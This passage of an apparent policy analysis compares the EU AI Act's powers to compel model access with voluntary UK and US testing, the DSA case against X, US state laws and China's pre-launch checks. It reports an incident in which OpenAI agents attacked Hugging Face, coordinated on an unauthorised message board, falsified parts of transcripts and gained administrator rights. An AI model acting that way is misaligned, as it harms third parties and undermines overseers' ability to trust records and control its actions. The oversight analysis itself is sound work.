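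| Daily penalties | Mentioned, but without rules | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Unannounced inspections | No | Yes |

BSA objected to the lack of an oral hearing and a hearing officer. It argued, fairly, that written submissions may not be enough in disputes about a model's architecture or training. If the provider's engineers believe that a faulty grading program produced the 30 per cent score, they could demonstrate the fault in ten minutes, while a written explanation might take five pages and still leave officials unsure. The Commission would also benefit, because discovering a mistake at a hearing is much cheaper than discovering it in court. In technical cases, the Commission should invite the engineers to a meeting, and nothing in the Implementing Regulation prevents it from doing so.

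The lack of a hearing officer is the greater loss for providers. In competition cases, this official, who is outside the investigating team, settles disputes over deadlines and access to documents. Under the AI Act, the Commission department running the case will in practice handle these disputes itself. This saves the Commission time, but probably only a few weeks in a case that could spend years in court.

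### The closed circle

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask for access to the Commission's file so that it can respond to the evidence. Article 8 of the Implementing Regulation sets up two levels of access. The provider receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can see the rest of the file, normally without redactions. They can't be employees of the provider, and they can't show it what they read. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both that person and the provider must tell the Commission.

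In the chatbot case, the file would contain the 400 network tasks, the transcripts, the grading code and perhaps other companies' risk thresholds. The closed circle lets an outside expert look for errors in the tasks without giving the provider's engineers a chance to train the model on them. It also keeps the other companies' thresholds from the provider's management. But it excludes the provider's engineers, who know the model best, so the outside expert might miss a configuration error that they would spot immediately.

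The circle has one week to ask for a document to go to the provider in redacted form, or for more outside experts to join. If its members got the file on Friday 8 October, they would have until the 15th to ask, and the provider's reply to the findings would be due ten days later. The Commission may have to consult whoever supplied the document before it answers the circle's request, so the provider should request an extension as soon as the findings arrive. The provider may also have trouble finding experts, because many of the people who can check an AI evaluation work for organisations that the Commission or a competitor has already hired.

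CCIA Europe had the opposite concern, that people in the circle would see too much. It wanted access limited to those who need to know, and more than one week for companies to object when the Commission plans to disclose information they consider secret. The period remained one week. Under Article 8(4), the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances if the harm from disclosing it would outweigh the benefit to the defence.

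That exception needs careful handling. In *Solvay SA v Commission of the European Communities* (1995), the Court of First Instance annulled a decision about a soda ash cartel because the Commission had withheld documents that might have helped the company. The court held that the Commission can't decide alone which documents are useful to the defence. Solvay won a related case in 2011, partly because the Commission had lost some of its file. An AI evaluation produces many results that might help the provider, such as the 21 per cent score at the provider's own settings, so the testers should keep all of them.

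The right of access doesn't extend to internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel. The Commission may still disclose them if it needs them to prove an infringement. A dispute seems likely over whether an appointed expert's working notes count as internal documents. If the notes show that the expert doubted a result the Commission relies on, *Solvay* suggests that the closed circle should see them.

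### How long the Commission has

Article 10 of the Implementing Regulation gives the Commission five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the infringement or, if it continued, from the day it stopped. Any action the Commission takes for its investigation restarts the five years. The article's examples are requests for information or access, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. The total can't exceed ten years, not counting time while the Commission's decision is before the EU courts.

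Suppose the chatbot's provider fixes its testing on 30 June 2027:

| Event | Last day for a fine |
|---|---|
| The infringement ends on 30 June 2027 | 30 June 2032 |
| The Commission requests information on 1 March 2030 | 1 March 2035 |
| It opens proceedings on 1 February 2035 | 30 June 2037, because of the ten-year limit |
| A court case over its decision lasts 30 months | End of December 2039 |

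CCIA Europe wanted the list of actions to be exhaustive, and each action to pause the five-year period instead of restarting it, but the final text adopts neither idea. Under competition law, an action restarts the period only once the authority has notified at least one of the companies involved. The final text lacks this safeguard, so a provider under the AI Act might not know that its five-year period had restarted. Uuk supported these rules and noted that the five-year period matches competition law and the two platform laws. That is true for main infringements, but competition law allows only three years for procedural ones, such as refusing to answer questions.

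The text refers to court proceedings about "the decision of the Commission" without specifying which decision. If a challenge to an access decision also suspends the time limit, a provider cannot use up the Commission's time by suing early. If only a challenge to the fine suspends it, a long court case over access leaves the Commission with less time.

### Challenging the fine

Under Article 101(5), the EU courts have "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines and can cancel, reduce or increase them. This power helps justify a system in which the Commission investigates, charges and punishes the same company. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine from Italy's competition authority because a court could review the whole case afterwards.

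The EU courts limit the latitude they give the Commission on technical questions. In *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case, the Court of Justice said that judges must check whether evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it supports the conclusions. A provider would use each of these tests to challenge the model evaluation. It might argue that the grading program was unreliable, that officials left out runs with lower scores, or that a 30 per cent success rate on undefended networks doesn't show a serious risk to real ones.

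Such arguments can overturn even a very large fine. In 2009 the Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion over rebates to computer makers, and supported its case with a test of whether an equally efficient competitor could have matched the rebates. The General Court annulled the fine in 2022 after finding errors in how the Commission ran the test, and the Court of Justice upheld that judgment in 2024.

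## What voluntary testing and other access laws have shown

The Commission has not completed an evaluation, so the best evidence of what compelled access might yield comes from elsewhere. The UK and US governments test models with the companies' consent, outside researchers have investigated OpenAI at its invitation, and the Commission has used similar powers against online platforms.

### Testing by agreement

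The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a research organisation inside a government department and depends on companies agreeing to let it test their models. Many agree, and AISI reports studying more than 30 frontier systems in two years.

Voluntary testing can involve deep access to a company's systems. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described giving UK AISI model versions without some of their guardrails, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. US CAISI found security flaws in a different OpenAI product, which the company says it fixed within one business day.

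The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, reached testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. CIO Dive reports that the agreements cover testing before and after release. HPCwire's *Commerce's CAISI Signs Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Testing Pacts* adds that the centre gets versions of the models with the safeguards removed.

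By May the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* says every major US frontier lab now takes part, though Meta isn't among the five companies with agreements.

A government that simply asks can therefore get much of what Article 92 lets the Commission order. It can also get access to models before release, when the Commission has no power to demand it.

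### The UK's December 2026 test

On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from its hardest cybersecurity test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network had stronger security than earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures for three OpenAI models:

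| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The test conditions limit what these results mean. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) warns that the results don't reflect performance with safeguards on. No security team was defending the network either, so a model could work for 15 hours without anyone noticing and shutting it out, which a real intruder can't count on.

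The third condition was a setup error that gave the model extra access, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. Nobody can tell from the published success rate how often the model would have got in without it. To find out, the institute would have to correct the error and run the test again.

Twelve successes in 12 independent runs would let the institute be 95 per cent confident that the true success rate is above about 78 per cent. That figure applies only to this network, with the head start and no defenders. Another dozen runs on the same network would narrow the estimate but provide little evidence about other companies' networks.

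The comparison between models is stronger evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the network that its successors broke into, so unless it faced different conditions, the newer models are much more capable. The institute also concluded that the results support OpenAI's rating of both newer models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A result like this would show a regulator that a model is dangerous, but not that its provider had breached its legal obligations.

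The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's release, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated 17 November. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours total about 185 hours, but four days have only 96, so the institute must have done some of them at the same time. It could work this fast because it had already spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. The Commission's access periods could also be short, but only if its tests are ready before it signs the order.

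### METR's six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days on OpenAI's premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found and the terms they worked under.

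The investigators got about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, plus a copy of the main message board that the agents had used without permission. They talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safety filters to help with the analysis, and raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The new limit is more than 600 times the capacity in the sample access decision for the chatbot. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing. If the Commission orders a provider to hand over transcripts on this scale, it should make sure it has the means to read them.

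With this access, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. To check whether OpenAI had given it everything, METR picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The Commission could use the same method with any provider that keeps two independent records of the same events.

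The first set of about 285 transcripts had been less complete because OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI invited METR back and supplied a much broader set. Under a formal order, that exchange could have taken weeks of correspondence.

METR's access had significant gaps, however. It had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not run the main model involved in the attack, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. The investigators could read what the agents had done but could not test how the model would behave in other circumstances. They also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they expect that those agents made errors nobody caught.

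Some of the records may not have been reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of at least 7 per cent of the transcripts, though only in small and obvious ways. It saw no sign that they had successfully altered the message board, but it couldn't rule this out. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, its agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it.

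OpenAI also limited METR's investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned fixes and how training had produced the behaviour. A regulator would arguably most want to know about the role of training, and the only account of it came from OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company found evidence that training may have inadvertently rewarded some of the conduct that contributed to the attack.

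The Commission could choose its own dates and questions, and could fine OpenAI for misleading answers. But it might not get everything METR got, because it has no power to interview a model provider's staff, and Article 92 probably doesn't cover a model that the company never released.

### What consent buys, and what it can't secure

Evaluation is much faster when the company consents than when a regulator compels it. METR reached its agreement with OpenAI on 29 July, started work on site that evening and published its report on 26 August. The Commission had sent its first formal information requests two days earlier.

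Companies that consent to testing also give help that is difficult for a regulator to order. They explain their systems, notice when a tester has misunderstood something and find extra data. An unwilling company can comply fully with an order without offering any of this help.

But companies can refuse to give access, or give it only after release. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading labs had not given the UK's AISI access before release, five months after the government announced a plan for such testing. Google told TIME in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with AISI only after releasing it. Governments don't need consent to test open-weight models, and AISI has measured how far these lag behind the frontier. The models that governments can't test are therefore mostly closed ones from companies that refuse access.

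Access can also depend on who requests it. The UK institute, AISI, tested Anthropic's Mythos before release and reports that it later received a newer checkpoint, which performed better. The EU's AI Office was still struggling to get access to Mythos in July.

Companies that cooperate may even look worse than those that don't. Only OpenAI's models have published results on Zero Energy, although the institute expects to test other labs' models in future. Readers learned that OpenAI's models can break into a hardened network, but not whether its competitors' models can too. A regulator that can compel access could test them all and publish the results together.

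Publication is another weak point. Brundage and colleagues observe that outside access usually rests on private contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. METR's terms were better than most. It could describe the scope of its work, and it says its report notes every redaction important to its conclusions. Still, OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets.

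METR, which depends on developers' invitations, wrote that it knew its report might discourage them from inviting researchers in after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions.

Agreements are also vulnerable to politics. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the US centre had renegotiated its 2024 deals with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new administration's priorities. The centre has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence.

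The American government's other arrangements are voluntary as well. It finalised a testing framework in August but had not released it by September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Later that month, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on AI safety practices. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord as a set of voluntary commitments.

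### Compelled access to X

The Digital Services Act gives the Commission stronger investigative powers over very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 lets it demand the data it needs to check compliance and an explanation of how a platform's algorithms work and how the company tests them. Vetted researchers can also get data under Article 40. Article 69 lets officials inspect a company's premises with outside experts and demand explanations of its algorithms. Article 72 lets the Commission order access to databases and algorithms and require a company to preserve documents.

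A platform that refuses an inspection or defies an order under Article 72 faces a fine of up to 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The maximum fine for breaking the law's main duties is 6 per cent.

The Commission's longest-running test of these powers is its case against the social network X. It opened proceedings on 18 December 2023 over matters including illegal content, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data. In July 2024 it issued preliminary findings that X's blue checkmarks misled users about who was verified, that its advertising archive was inadequate and that the company obstructed researchers who wanted public data.

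On 17 January 2025 the Commission gave X until 15 February to hand over internal documents about its recommender system, which selects the posts users see. It ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to the algorithms until the end of the year. It also requested access to some of X's commercial APIs, so that officials could examine content moderation and the spread of posts for themselves. The API request is the closest precedent in EU law for an access decision about an AI model.

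The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case. The fine covered only the three points in the 2024 findings, which the Commission made six months before it asked for the APIs. Anyone could see most of that evidence without special access, by buying a checkmark or searching the advertising archive.

In January 2026, a year after requesting the APIs, the Commission had announced no finding based on them, and its inquiry into the recommender system was still open. It widened the inquiry because X was moving to a recommender based on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI. It also opened a new investigation into Grok's use on X and extended the order to preserve documents to the end of 2026. X challenged the €120 million fine in the EU's General Court in February. If that case takes as long as Facebook's challenge to a demand for documents,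 the judgment will come in late 2028.

Here, the system changed while officials were studying it, as AI models do, and the Commission first proved what it could see from outside. In an AI case, its earliest results would probably come from testing the product on sale, even if deeper access eventually mattered more. One case can't show how well a power works, though, and this one is politically unusual because the US government has openly objected to European action against American platforms.

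Partial compliance may be a more common problem than open refusal. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had burdensome procedures for requesting public data, which often left researchers with partial or unreliable data. An AI provider could hinder regulators in a similar way by giving them a slow API and incomplete transcripts.

### What American states require

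California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

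Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it gives officials no power to test a model to check those statements. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

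New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office will receive disclosures, but the act doesn't give it the right to run the models.

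Illinois's 2026 frontier AI bill adds a yearly audit by an independent firm. This improves on self-reporting because an auditor can check internal records that a company would never publish. But the company hires the auditor, and the state gets a report instead of access to the model. A separate Illinois law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, but puts no testing duties on the model's developer.

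State officials have older tools, such as subpoenas. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, according to Axios. Subpoenas usually produce documents and testimony. In a lawsuit, the federal rules of civil procedure also let each side ask to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" the other's electronic information, so a judge could in principle order access to a model.

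The *New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI shows a problem with examining data on a provider's own systems. OpenAI let the newspaper's experts search its training data on two virtual machines that it controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the search data on one of them. They recovered much of it, but without the folder structure and file names, and the newspaper said its experts had to redo a week's work. The newspaper had no reason to think the deletion was intentional, and OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspaper had requested. Whatever the cause, evaluators who work on a provider's systems should keep their own copies of their results.

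### Testing before launch in China

China is the only one of these jurisdictions where regulators routinely test models as a condition of launch. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules cover services offered to the public in China, so a company can develop a model internally without meeting these requirements.

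Article 17 of the measures imposes the assessment duty. Article 19 comes closer to compelled access, because it requires providers to cooperate with inspections, explain their training data and algorithms, and give the authorities "necessary" technical and data support. It doesn't mention weights, but a regulator could probably interpret that support to include them. Authorities can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service.

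A national standard that took effect in November 2025 sets out how companies should test their own models. They need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable. Models must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions that they should refuse. Regulators also run tests themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials were questioning models from companies including ByteDance and Alibaba, and that one team had done its testing in a company's office.

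Much of this testing concerns political content, so it offers little guidance on how to measure a model's ability to hack or judge safeguards against hacking. It does show that licensing gives regulators leverage, because a company that stalls can't launch its product.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who may demand access | To what | When | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission | A general-purpose model, including its code and internals | After release, if formal replies are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
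| EU Digital Services Act | The Commission; for data, also a national regulator | A very large platform's data, algorithms and premises | Once the Commission has designated the platform | Up to 1% of turnover for obstruction; daily penalties for refusing an inspection |
| UK institute | Nobody; the company agrees | Whatever the company agrees to, often without safeguards | Mostly before release | None |
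| US centre | Nobody; the company agrees | Whatever the company agrees to, including versions without safeguards | Before and after release | None |
| California | Nobody, for the model itself | Safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports | Since 1 January 2026 | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York | Nobody, for the model itself | Safety frameworks, disclosures and incident reports | From 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
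| Illinois's 2026 bill | An auditor hired by the developer | The records needed for the audit | Once a year | Civil penalties |
| China | The internet regulator and other authorities | The service, explanations of data and algorithms, and technical support | Before public launch and during inspections | Warnings, orders to correct and suspension |
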